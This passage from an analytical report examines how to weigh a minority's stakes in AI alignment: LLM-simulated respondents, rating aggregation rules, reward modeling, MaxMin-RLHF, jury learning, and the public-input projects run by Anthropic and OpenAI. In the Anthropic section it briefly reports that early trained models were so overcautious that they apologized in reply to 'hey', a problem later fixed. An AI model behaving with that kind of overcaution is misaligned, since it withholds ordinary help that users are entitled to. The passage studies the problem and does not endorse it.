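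The errors are also uneven across groups. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that simulated surveys were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study from Singapore in which simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44. Models can also exaggerate how far groups differ. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-3.5, simulating Americans' answers, inflated hostility between parties and races about sevenfold.

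In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied how such errors arise. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, including Black women, non-binary people, people with ADHD and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then asked four language models to answer as members of each group, and checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of real members or to the outsiders' imitations.

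When four models answered as people with impaired vision about what their life in America is like, their output was significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures per model). The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people. One model, answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, began by apologizing for being unable to "visually observe the nuances" of the Mexican border.

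Wang and colleagues call this "misportrayal" and trace it to the training text. People seldom mention their own identity when they write, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders. The result was worst for White people, at 23 of 24, and their identity is also more likely to be mentioned by others. The problem therefore extends beyond disadvantaged groups. It probably affects benefits claimants, since journalists and politicians write so much about them. Giving the model a typical name instead of a label helped somewhat for Black men and women, but no name indicates that someone can't see.

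They also found flattening, meaning that simulated members of a group were too alike. When the researchers sorted replies into five categories, 100 replies from GPT-4 usually fell into only about three. Making the output more random didn't solve this, because the text turned into nonsense before it became as varied as people's answers.

Those models date from 2023, and newer ones write far better. But Kumagae and Kaneko found a related problem in six models available in 2026. Their concern was that simulated answers can add up to the right totals and still describe the wrong people. Take an invented survey that asks 100 claimants whether they can use a telephone helpline and whether they can use a website:

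| | Real claimants | Simulated claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Can use both | 65 | 60 |
| Can use only the website | 15 | 20 |
| Can use only the telephone | 15 | 20 |
| Can use neither | 5 | 0 |

In both columns, 20 people can't use the telephone and 20 can't use the website. An agency that relied on the simulation would conclude that a helpline and a website together reach everybody, and it would offer no service that the five people who need help at a desk could use.

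Kumagae and Kaneko measured how well simulated respondents cover the range of real people by matching each real respondent with the simulated one whose answers to 100 questions were most similar. They found the distance within which 95 percent of real respondents had a match, then divided it by the same distance for matches between real respondents. A score of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage. On two American surveys, the six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Picking each answer separately at random, in proportion to how often real respondents gave it, scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than any model on the same survey.

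That comparison slightly favors the random draw, because it used the real totals and the models did not. More capable models came close to the random draw or beat it in some settings. None matched a simple statistical method that also reproduced the links between answers to pairs of questions, but that method requires real answers.

### Finding questions and casting votes

An organizer can tolerate these errors when using the simulation only to find things to look into. If a model's output suggests that screening reports might mix up people with the same name, an official can pull some reports and check, losing about an hour if the suggestion is wrong. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) examines a similar use, trying out a questionnaire before real people see it.

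An organizer can get a long list of possible harms from a model without asking it to impersonate a member of a disadvantaged group, such as a blind person. Wang and colleagues asked models for possible harms from an invented app and for ideas on two other subjects. Giving the models random descriptions, such as someone with a cat named George, usually produced a wider range of answers than giving them a race, gender or age. A list of harms made this way will still have gaps, given how rarely the models in the DOCKET study drew on personal experience.

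If an agency let simulated claimants vote, adding more of them wouldn't correct a bias in the model, just as more comments don't correct a bias in a consultation. The agency could generate 10,000 claimants for very little money, but if the model is 12.8 points off, as in the worst case that Morris and colleagues found, the result will be about as far off with 10,000 as with 1,000.

Better models may reduce the error, but it would still be unclear who authorized the vote. Suppose the benefits agency accepts that claimants deserve 68 percent of the weight, and then has a model cast their votes. Whoever chose the model and wrote the descriptions controls 68 percent of the decision, and the claimants don't know that votes are being cast for them. A trustee for a child has similar power, but people can at least ask the trustee to explain her decisions, and can replace her. The Pew Research Center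 similarly says that AI may get better at imitating people's answers to polls, but that the purpose of polling is to ask real people.

### Choosing a substitute and recording its limits

An organizer could choose as follows:

1. **Try the group first.** Offer payment, an interpreter and a time that suits them. Write down how many people were invited and how many came.
2. **Decide what the substitute is for.** Any of the three can help to find possible harms. For estimating how common an opinion is, only a survey of real members will do, and for a binding vote the group needs to have chosen its representative.
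3. **Pick the substitute closest to the harm.** If an organization works with the people affected, start there, and ask which of them it rarely sees. If none exists, recruit a workshop by experience, such as having lost a payment, and not only by race or gender.
4. **Look for the people still missing.** A second, smaller source may cover them, such as a night shelter or a few interviews in Spanish.
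5. **Check a simulation against real members before relying on it.** *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) sets out three options: trust the output, correct it or walk away. The choice depends on what evidence there is from the people in question. A random sample of 50 claimants has a margin of about 14 points, so it would expose only large errors. If the organizer can't find even 50, nothing justifies counting the simulated answers.
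6. **Return the result to the people it describes.** Show them the draft rule in their own language, pay them to criticize it, and publish what changed.

The record can be short. For the benefits chatbot, the agency might write that it invited 60 claimants and four came, so it consulted a welfare-rights charity that works only in English and sees few deaf people. The charity pointed out that casual employers often don't issue payslips, and the agency changed the chatbot's instructions. The charity could not say how many claimants would accept a slower decision in return for a human check, so the agency left that question open and set a date to ask them.

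## Combining judgments when a minority has more at stake

Suppose the benefits agency's outreach works, and 90 caseworkers and 10 claimants honestly rate two chatbot responses about a claimant with a missing document. Response A advises stopping the payment until the document arrives. Response B advises paying while somebody checks. On a scale from 0 to 10, every caseworker rates A at 6 and B at 5, and every claimant rates A at 0 and B at 8. The agency must turn these 200 ratings into one policy, and which response wins depends on how it combines them.

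### Five ways to count the same ratings

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90 votes | 10 votes | A |
| Mean rating | 5.4 | 5.3 | A |
| Mean, with each claimant counted three times | 4.5 | 5.75 | B |
| Product of all the ratings | 0 | more than 0 | B |
| Max-min rule (rating from the worst-off group) | 0 | 5 | B |

A majority vote uses only each person's ranking of the responses, so it does not require comparing one person's ratings with another's.

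Using the mean assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. Caseworkers gain 90 points in total from A and claimants lose 80, so A wins narrowly. Generous raters don't distort the result, because adding two points to all of someone's ratings helps A and B equally. But the scale stops at 0, so a claimant who would lose her flat can't rate A any lower than one who would have to borrow $20.

Extra weight can correct for this or express one of the moral views about stakes and poverty discussed earlier. Here, any weight above 1.125 per claimant makes B win. But if the ratings already reflect the full difference in stakes, tripling the claimants' ratings counts that difference twice.

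The max-min rule picks the response under which the worst-off group does best. It assumes levels are comparable between groups, so a claimant's 0 is worse than a caseworker's 5, but it doesn't matter how much worse. If claimants were more generous raters and rated A 7 and B 10, the rule would pick A, although they would still prefer B.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also discusses multiplying people's ratings, which favors responses with broad approval over those that divide people. This method assumes that zero means the same thing to everyone, and a single zero makes a response's total score zero. In the example, A would still have lost to B if claimants had rated it 1, but would have won if they had rated it 2.

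*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats rules for combining judgments as expressing different moral priorities, so accuracy tests can't settle the choice between them. The choice also depends on the raters' role. According to Coyne, a single majority answer often makes sense when annotators stand in for the designers, and is defensible on factual questions. An agency that wants to know what a community thinks should keep the percentage of raters who gave each answer. If the raters have authority to decide, the agency needs a moral argument for its rule, and that argument may support weighting by group.

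### What reward models leave out

RLHF usually starts from comparisons, so the agency would record only that 90 percent of people preferred A. A reward model trained on this data would score A higher than B by ln 9, or about 2.2. The gap would be the same if the claimants had only slightly preferred B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything, such as who is answering, that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most students a little reading, but poorer students may never learn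 how they could afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that ordinary reward modeling ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the others. The measure is named after an 18th-century voting rule. In a short proof by Halpern and colleagues, training adjusts each response's score until its predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often must end up with the higher score.

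With only A and B to compare, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. Adding other responses can change it. Suppose the developer also tests nine badly worded versions of B, which everyone ranks just below B itself. Caseworkers still put A first, and claimants put A last. A beats each of the ten other responses with 90 percent support, so its Borda count is 0.90. B gets 10 percent against A and 100 percent against its nine bad copies, which averages

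(0.1 + 9) / 10 = 0.91

B now gets the highest reward, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Nine bad copies of A would have widened A's lead instead. Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so how well a minority fares can depend on which rewordings the developer happens to sample.

When annotators disagree, many developers train on only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Under that rule, A would win all ten of its contests and B would win nine, so the bad copies would no longer help the claimants.

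The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response. Real reward models score all responses with one set of parameters, which can cause errors even when annotators agree. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which such a model ranks one response below another that every annotator likes less.

Better training can't fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from comparisons alone. Asking for ratings would help, and so would recording which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but that two comparisons each are enough, under some assumptions, to identify the different types of people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social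 Choice* (2026) notes that the data often omit annotators' identities or types, which may be needed to find the model with the highest average reward across types.

A developer can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores. They tested the models on Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which was which. In one version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, which suggests that the combined judgments depended on information the models lacked.

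They then judged each response by the low end of its range. The reward model preferred a harmful answer on 13 percent of trick prompts, down from 25 percent under ordinary training, while its accuracy on helpfulness dropped from 68 to 66 percent. In the benefits example, this method would favor B, because A's range goes down to 0. But the range doesn't show who gave the low scores, so the method protects a small group of landlords as much as a small group of claimants.

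### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes the choice of people explicit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed it for software that detects abusive comments. It works as follows:

1. Collect ratings along with facts about each annotator, such as gender, race and politics.
2. Train a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment.
3. Decide who should sit on a jury, for example six women and six men, with half of the jurors Black.
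4. Draw many juries that fit this description and predict each juror's rating.
5. Average the ratings within each jury and take the median result across juries.

In the benefits example, a jury of twelve with one claimant would rate A 5.5 and B 5.25. Replacing one caseworker with a second claimant would change the ratings to 5.0 for A and 5.5 for B, so a single seat determines which option rates higher.

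Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. On a scale from 0 to 4, their model's predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that ignored who was rating. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyze 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times the share of non-White people in the original data and changed 14 percent of the software's decisions.

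Unlike a model answering "as a claimant," the software bases each simulated juror on a real person's ratings. It still has to fill gaps with data from similar people, and Gordon and colleagues warn that this could erase unusual views, especially in small groups.

### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the max-min rule to chatbot training. They look for the model that maximizes

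(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (distance from the original model)

Their method works without data on who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts her choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group the chatbot currently serves worst and adjusts the chatbot to serve that group better.

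Chakraborty and colleagues first showed how a single reward model harms a minority. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 percent of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose from 67 to 72 percent.

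The evidence that the remedy works is weaker. In one test, a chatbot trained with the max-min method beat the original model 60 percent of the time by the smaller group's standards, compared with 45 percent for ordinary training on data where the larger group outnumbered the smaller ten to one. But the max-min chatbot appears to have learned from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on equal groups, which scored 52 percent. The test also had only 50 prompts. In an earlier test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated people wanted cheerful film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. The method produced reviews that were both cheerful and short, but this was an easy case because neither group minded what the other wanted.

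Caseworkers and claimants want incompatible things, so a trained chatbot might mix its answers. If it gives A with probability *p*, caseworkers average 5 + *p* and claimants 8 − 8*p*. The lower average is highest when *p* is one third, which gives both groups 5.33. A third of claimants with a missing document would then have their payments stopped, even though the averages look fair.

Rewards are also hard to compare across groups. Comparisons between responses show only the gaps in their scores, so adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model fits the data equally well. Which group counts as worst off can therefore depend on each reward model's arbitrary zero point.

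Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this by comparing prediction errors. They use direct preference optimization and look for the language model that minimizes

the largest loss of any group

where a group's loss measures how badly the model predicts that group's choices. After each comparison, the method multiplies the weight of the annotator's group by a number that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weight and have losses of 0.3 and 1.2. With a step size of 0.5, one update for each makes their weights proportional to e^0.15 and e^0.6, or 39 and 61 percent. A correction for group size keeps groups with little data from falling behind.

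Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's small Gemma-2B model. The worst-served country did better than under ordinary training, and the gaps between countries narrowed. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, the two worst served were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a group can be badly served for reasons other than size. The researchers treated each country's most popular answer as its preference, which removed minority answers within each country before training began.

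A group can have a high loss even if the subject hardly matters to its members, because they disagree with one another or answer carelessly. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst case can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that trades worst-case performance against the average. How to choose that setting is still an open question.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

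Later researchers have mostly tried to make these methods more stable. *MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable, so it proposes combining preferences after training. *APPA* (2026) finds that weights that adapt during training give the worst-served group a better result than averaging does, and even a better result than always following the lowest-scoring group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also finds that adaptive weights help the worst-served group more than averaging does.

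Two methods treat the strength of people's preferences differently. *MixDPO* (2026) tries to model it, and observes that most earlier methods assume everyone's preferences are equally strong. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scores each response relative to the rewards of the group concerned, so that a large group's standards don't override a small one's. If the method also divides by the usual spread of the group's scores, as such methods often do, a caseworker's one-point preference could count as much as a claimant's eight-point one.

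Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, trained separate reward models for simulated raters with different tastes. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. They attribute the original gap to a majority dominating two minorities, but the 60 raters were split into three equal groups of 20. The result may show that separating conflicting tastes helps, but it doesn't test what happens to people who are outnumbered.

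Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, go further and let a chatbot give different answers to different users. They measure "distortion", the satisfaction a group would get from the best fixed mix of answers divided by what it actually gets. Their method limits distortion for every group at once, even when groups overlap. With unlimited data, the limit is

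(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

where β measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. More reliable choices make it worse because hesitation carries information. If people always pick their favorite, their choices no longer show how much they care.

In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, so in the benefits example it would always give A.

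Giving A to the caseworkers and B to the claimants would raise the average rating to 6.2. This would be an excellent solution if the two groups were making separate choices, but they are rating advice about the same payment, which the agency will either stop or continue. The caseworker uses the chatbot, so a chatbot that adapted to its user would give A. Personalization can help minorities among a chatbot's users, but it may make things worse for people who are affected by its advice and don't use it themselves.

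### Consensus across opinion groups

Organizers who collect written principles face a related problem in deciding which ones to keep. Polis is an online tool in which participants write short statements and vote on one another's. It places people who voted alike close together on a map and then divides them into opinion groups. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used Polis to choose principles for a chatbot and found two such groups.

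They ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated agreement rates of all the groups:

score = (agreement in group 1) × (agreement in group 2) × …

With two groups, this is the probability that one person drawn at random from each would both agree. Suppose the statement is "Advise stopping the payment whenever a document is missing." In a group with 90 percent of participants, 95 percent agree, and in a group with the other 10 percent, 40 percent agree. Pooling everyone gives

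0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

while group-aware consensus gives

0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38

The formula ignores group size, so the small group's objection counts in full.

This protection depends on the software finding the right group. It sorts people by their votes on all the statements, and claimants may vote like many other people on everything except benefits. Suppose they end up in a group with 30 percent of participants, whose other members agree with the statement at 95 percent. Agreement in that group is then

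(10 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.95) / 30 = 0.77

and the score is 0.95 × 0.77, or about 0.73. The claimants think exactly what they thought before, but the score has almost doubled. It would even have passed the effective cutoff of 0.723 in Anthropic's experiment with the method.

The score also falls as the number of groups grows. With 95 percent agreement in every group, the score is 0.90 for two groups and 0.77 for five, so an organizer shouldn't apply the same cutoff to both.

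Group-aware consensus lets a minority keep out a principle that would hurt it, but it also lets the majority keep out one that would protect the minority. If 95 percent of claimants and 40 percent of caseworkers agree with the statement "Never advise stopping a payment before a person has checked the file," the score is again 0.38. If the constitution then has no rule on missing documents, the chatbot will follow its other training, which may have come from people who never claimed benefits.

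Proportional voting can address this when the organizer is choosing a set of principles. Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, compare two methods from the 1890s. Under Thiele's method, each person contributes 1 point for the first chosen principle they support, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the organizer picks the set with the highest total. Suppose the organizer will choose ten principles, and the 90 caseworkers and 10 claimants support entirely separate lists. A tenth principle for the caseworkers would add 90/10, or 9 points, while a first one for the claimants would add 10. The claimants therefore get one of the ten principles.

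Phragmén's method gives everyone imaginary money at the same steady rate, and supporters of a principle pool their money to buy it a place. Its results can differ from those of Thiele's method when the groups share a principle. Suppose 75 landlords and 25 tenants all support one principle, such as honesty, each group also supports four of its own, and there are five places. Thiele's method picks the shared principle and all four of the landlords'. Phragmén's method picks the shared principle, three of the landlords' and one of the tenants'. Peters and Skowron describe Phragmén's method as giving voters similar power and Thiele's as spreading satisfaction fairly.

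Neither method accounts for stakes unless the organizer adds weights. Even a principle that makes the list may have little effect if another contradicts it. For example, a rule against stopping payments would need a statement of which rule takes priority in a conflict.

### Measuring influence by taking a group out

An organizer can check how much a group mattered by removing its answers and calculating the result again. This is how A's lead over B changes when the ten claimants are left out:

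| Rule | A's lead with everyone | A's lead without claimants | Does the winner change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80 points | 100 points | No |
| Mean rating | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |
| Mean, claimants counted three times | −1.25 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Max-min rule | −5 | 1 | Yes |

The claimants removed nine tenths of A's lead in the mean, but A still won, so publishing only the winner would suggest that they had no influence. The organizer should therefore publish both columns. Gordon and colleagues offer a similar check, which searches for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision.

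For a trained chatbot, the developer would retrain the model without the group's data and compare the two versions on the same prompts. Training results vary by chance, and removing any data can change a model. So the developer should also retrain without the data from random, equally large sets of annotators, and check whether removing the group's data makes a bigger difference. Retraining only the reward model would take less compute, but it wouldn't show how much reinforcement learning magnifies the change.

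Removing one group at a time can miss influence that two groups share. Suppose the raters include 12 claimants and 12 welfare advisers who rate the responses the same way. B wins on the mean rating, and still wins if the organizer removes either group, so each group seems unnecessary to the result. But A wins if the organizer removes both. The organizer should therefore also test removing groups with similar views together.

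### When extra weight goes wrong

Small samples are the most practical difficulty. Suppose ten groups of four people all like a response equally, with a true average of 6, and individual ratings typically vary by about 2 points. By luck alone, the lowest of the ten group averages will be around 4.5. A max-min rule would then favor whichever group's sample happened to include its harshest raters. Gordon and colleagues' software does not build a jury from a group with too few people, which is sensible but leaves that group without seats until somebody recruits more of its members.

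The guarantee from Brodkey and colleagues also weakens as groups shrink. With four possible responses, ten groups and 95 percent confidence, their formula guarantees nothing for a group that makes up 2 percent of users, even after 100,000 comparisons. The formula's upper limit on that group's dissatisfaction is higher than the measure's maximum. Methods often do better than their guarantees, but a developer shouldn't promise protection to a small group without oversampling it.

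People can also exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences under the Borda count, and the mean has the same weakness. If the ten claimants raised their ratings of B from 8 to 10, B would beat A by 5.5 to 5.4. Extra weight also tempts people to claim membership of the favored group. With claimants counted three times, six caseworkers could make A win again by posing as claimants and rating A 10 and B 0. The agency can prevent this by checking its own records, but tenants who have lost a flat to a screening report may have no proof, and demanding it would exclude some of the people the weight is meant to help.

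Identity categories often don't show who has the most at stake. Giving extra weight to all tenants would include people whom no landlord has ever turned down. Software can find groups without using labels, but it tends to divide people by whatever they disagree about most, which could be the length of the answers. In Gopinadh and colleagues' study, the groups differed in that kind of taste, and the software still recovered them only partly. As in recruitment, asking people directly about their experience would usually be better than either approach.

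The max-min rule can also give a small group a veto over trivial matters. Suppose 90 caseworkers rate one response 10 and another 5, while ten claimants rate them 4 and 4.5. The rule picks the second response, so each caseworker loses five points and each claimant gains half a point.

A minimum standard is less drastic. The agency could rule out any response that an affected group rates below 3 on average, then choose the remaining response with the highest mean. This would reject A in the main example but keep the caseworkers' favorite here. The agency should publish the minimum, like any weights, before the ratings come in.

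A third response may also be better than both A and B. Suppose C advises paying for two more weeks while the claimant looks for another form of proof, which spares caseworkers most of the checking. If caseworkers rate C 5.8 and claimants rate it 7, it averages 5.92 and beats A and B under every rule in the first table except majority vote. A would still win a majority vote 90 to 10, because each caseworker rates A 0.2 points higher than C.

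## What Anthropic and OpenAI did with public input

People's answers change a chatbot only if its developer acts on them, however an organizer combines them. Meta's forums and the industry-wide one produced survey results that the companies could use as they liked. Anthropic and OpenAI each went further in one project, turning the answers of about a thousand people into proposed rules for a chatbot. Both companies published enough detail to show where in the process some views were lost.

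### How Anthropic's participants chose principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. They considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI, but chose a sample of 1,002 adults meant to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They set no quota for race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it.

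Huang and colleagues also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In a pilot without this filter, participants had submitted spam and off-topic statements. The researchers didn't expect the filter to bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who had heard of ChatGPT would have failed the two screening questions, and a claimant can lose a payment because of a chatbot's advice without having read about chatbots.

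Participants used Polis to vote on one another's statements, and had to vote on 30 before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The published average of 34 votes per person appears to be the average per statement. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful or impossible to train into a model, which left 275. Even if all the votes had been on those 275 statements, each would have received only about 139 on average, and a group that made up 2 percent of participants would have cast about three of those 139.

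The team kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus, which is the product of the agreement rates in the two opinion groups that Polis found. It stopped at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, equivalent to roughly 85 percent agreement in each group. If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, more of the public's statements would have qualified.

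A vote to pass counts against a statement under this formula. Suppose 95 percent of one group agree with a rule, and in the other group 70 percent agree, 5 percent disagree and 25 percent pass. The rule scores 0.665 and fails, although hardly anyone opposed it. A rule that matters only to claimants could easily fail this way. Huang and colleagues did not analyze which statements people tended to pass on.

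### The statement about marginalized communities

One statement read, "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities." The organizers wrote it themselves, as one of 21 seed statements that showed participants what to submit. It is number 16 in the appendix, where it is tagged as potentially controversial.

The statement has no counterpart among the team's 75 final principles and isn't in the appendix's table of merged statements, so it almost certainly scored below 0.723. The appendix doesn't give its score or explain why the team dropped it. Huang and colleagues left out some statements because few people agreed with them, and others because the two opinion groups disagreed. They released the anonymized votes, so anyone could work out which reason applies here.

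Eight of the other seeds carried the "controversial" tag, and seven of those have no close counterpart in the result, including one on correcting historical injustices and one on respecting non-Western perspectives. This suggests that the two groups were divided, though many pass votes could have had the same effect.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the public's principles beside the company's 58. Four of the company's principles are about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, and another mentions the right to an adequate standard of living. The public's list has nothing similar, which isn't surprising because people in poorer countries had no vote.

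Under most of the principles that passed, a chatbot should treat everyone alike. One exception, which combines three similar statements, is that it should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. The method can therefore produce a rule that helps a minority. But accessible answers burden other users very little, whereas paying claimants while somebody checks their files takes caseworkers half an hour each. A principle about treating everyone equally well doesn't settle whether to stop the payment during the check.

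Huang and colleagues also chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of seeming to speak for particular groups. Both concerns are reasonable, but as a result nobody knows whether participants with disabilities, for instance, wanted more than the one principle they got.

### From the principles to a trained model

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Public" model used the public's 75 principles, and the "Standard" model used the company's 58. Both were trained on the same prompts. Huang and colleagues later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. For example, a principle about missing documents would have little effect if no training prompt mentioned a missing document.

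The first versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their harmful behavior. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness training data. It found that this weight mattered much more than expected, and participants had no say in it. Some individual principles did seem to have visible effects. The public's list included a principle preferring the least scary response, and the Public model declined to write a very scary story about death, while the Standard model wrote one.

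On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the Public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, including disability, race and socioeconomic status. Huang and colleagues describe the difference as clear but small. It was especially large for disability, which is consistent with the accessibility principle, but only retraining the model without that principle could show whether the principle was the cause. The two models did equally well on language and math tests.

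OpinionQA compares a model's answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the Standard model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

These results are compatible because the tests reward different habits. BBQ gives the model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it relies on a stereotype. For example, a question might say that a benefits claimant and an accountant applied for the same flat, then ask which of them will miss the rent. The right answer is that nobody can tell. In an opinion poll, most people give an opinion. The Public model more often declined to, which Huang and colleagues think explains its lower score there. The same caution may have helped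 it on BBQ, though they didn't test this.

Participants had also asked for something like this, because they chose principles about being impartial and preferring facts to opinions, and a chatbot that followed them would often keep quiet about politics. A model that mirrored public opinion perfectly would also repeat the public's prejudices. If 30 percent of Americans thought claimants were lazy, 30 percent of the model's answers would have to describe them as lazy.

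### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

Anthropic's participants started with a few examples and wrote their own rules, while OpenAI's helped check a finished document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US. Respondents could explain their answers in their own language, but all had to read English.

OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, rather than the Model Spec itself. Each request had four possible responses, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and three reflecting different opinions about the best answer. Participants ranked the responses, explained their ranking, rated criteria for a good response, and wrote their own.

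OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI points out that the ranking model's 80 percent agreement with participants may come partly from its earlier training on human preference data, rather than from what the Spec says. An average can also hide disagreement within a small group. If claimants made up 2 percent of participants and agreed only half the time, everyone else would need to agree just 80.6 percent of the time to produce the same figure.

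OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes:

1. An AI system looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed edits to the Spec and tested which of them raised agreement with participants.
2. A researcher read the answers and proposed edits, and an AI system checked whether participants' written reasons supported them.

The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognize an indirect hint of suicide, a preference the automated method missed. Both methods were used to find preferences that participants shared, so a change wanted by a few people with a lot at stake was unlikely to become a proposal.

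OpenAI's staff made the final choices, adopting some proposals, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified wording, because participants wanted what OpenAI had already intended the Spec to say. Others would have changed a principle, and OpenAI was less willing to change rules that users and businesses can't override. To explain its caution, OpenAI cites targeted political persuasion, which could do harm on a large scale even if each message looks acceptable, and erotica, which participants had judged without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

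OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with participants, and acknowledges that it may have misread what they meant. Suppose several people wrote that a benefits chatbot should have someone check the file before stopping a payment, and the proposal became "Mention that a check is possible." Those people would notice the difference if they saw the proposal.

### CoVal: keeping the reasons behind the rankings

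Participants' criteria for a good response can preserve details that a ranking loses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the criteria that OpenAI's participants rated and wrote. For each request, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own, which no one else rated. The cleaned dataset covers 986 requests, with about 15 criteria and 17 participants for each.

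In the full version, each criterion that a response meets adds

(mean rating) × (number of raters)^(1/4)

to its total. The score is this total divided by the highest total possible. Here is an invented example, in which a caseworker asks what to do about a claimant with a missing payslip:

| Criterion | Raters | Mean rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the missing document | 16 | 6 | 12 |
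| Advise stopping the payment at once | 16 | −3 | −6 |
| Mention that many casual employers never issue payslips | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The highest possible total is 22. A response that only names the document scores 12/22, or 55 percent, and one that also mentions casual employers scores 100 percent. If every rating counted equally, the first response would score 96/106, or 91 percent. The fourth root therefore gives the one claimant who wrote the last criterion much more influence than equal counting would.

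But this helps only if a claimant sees the request. If claimants made up 2 percent of participants and OpenAI assigned requests at random, about 71 percent of requests would reach no claimants.

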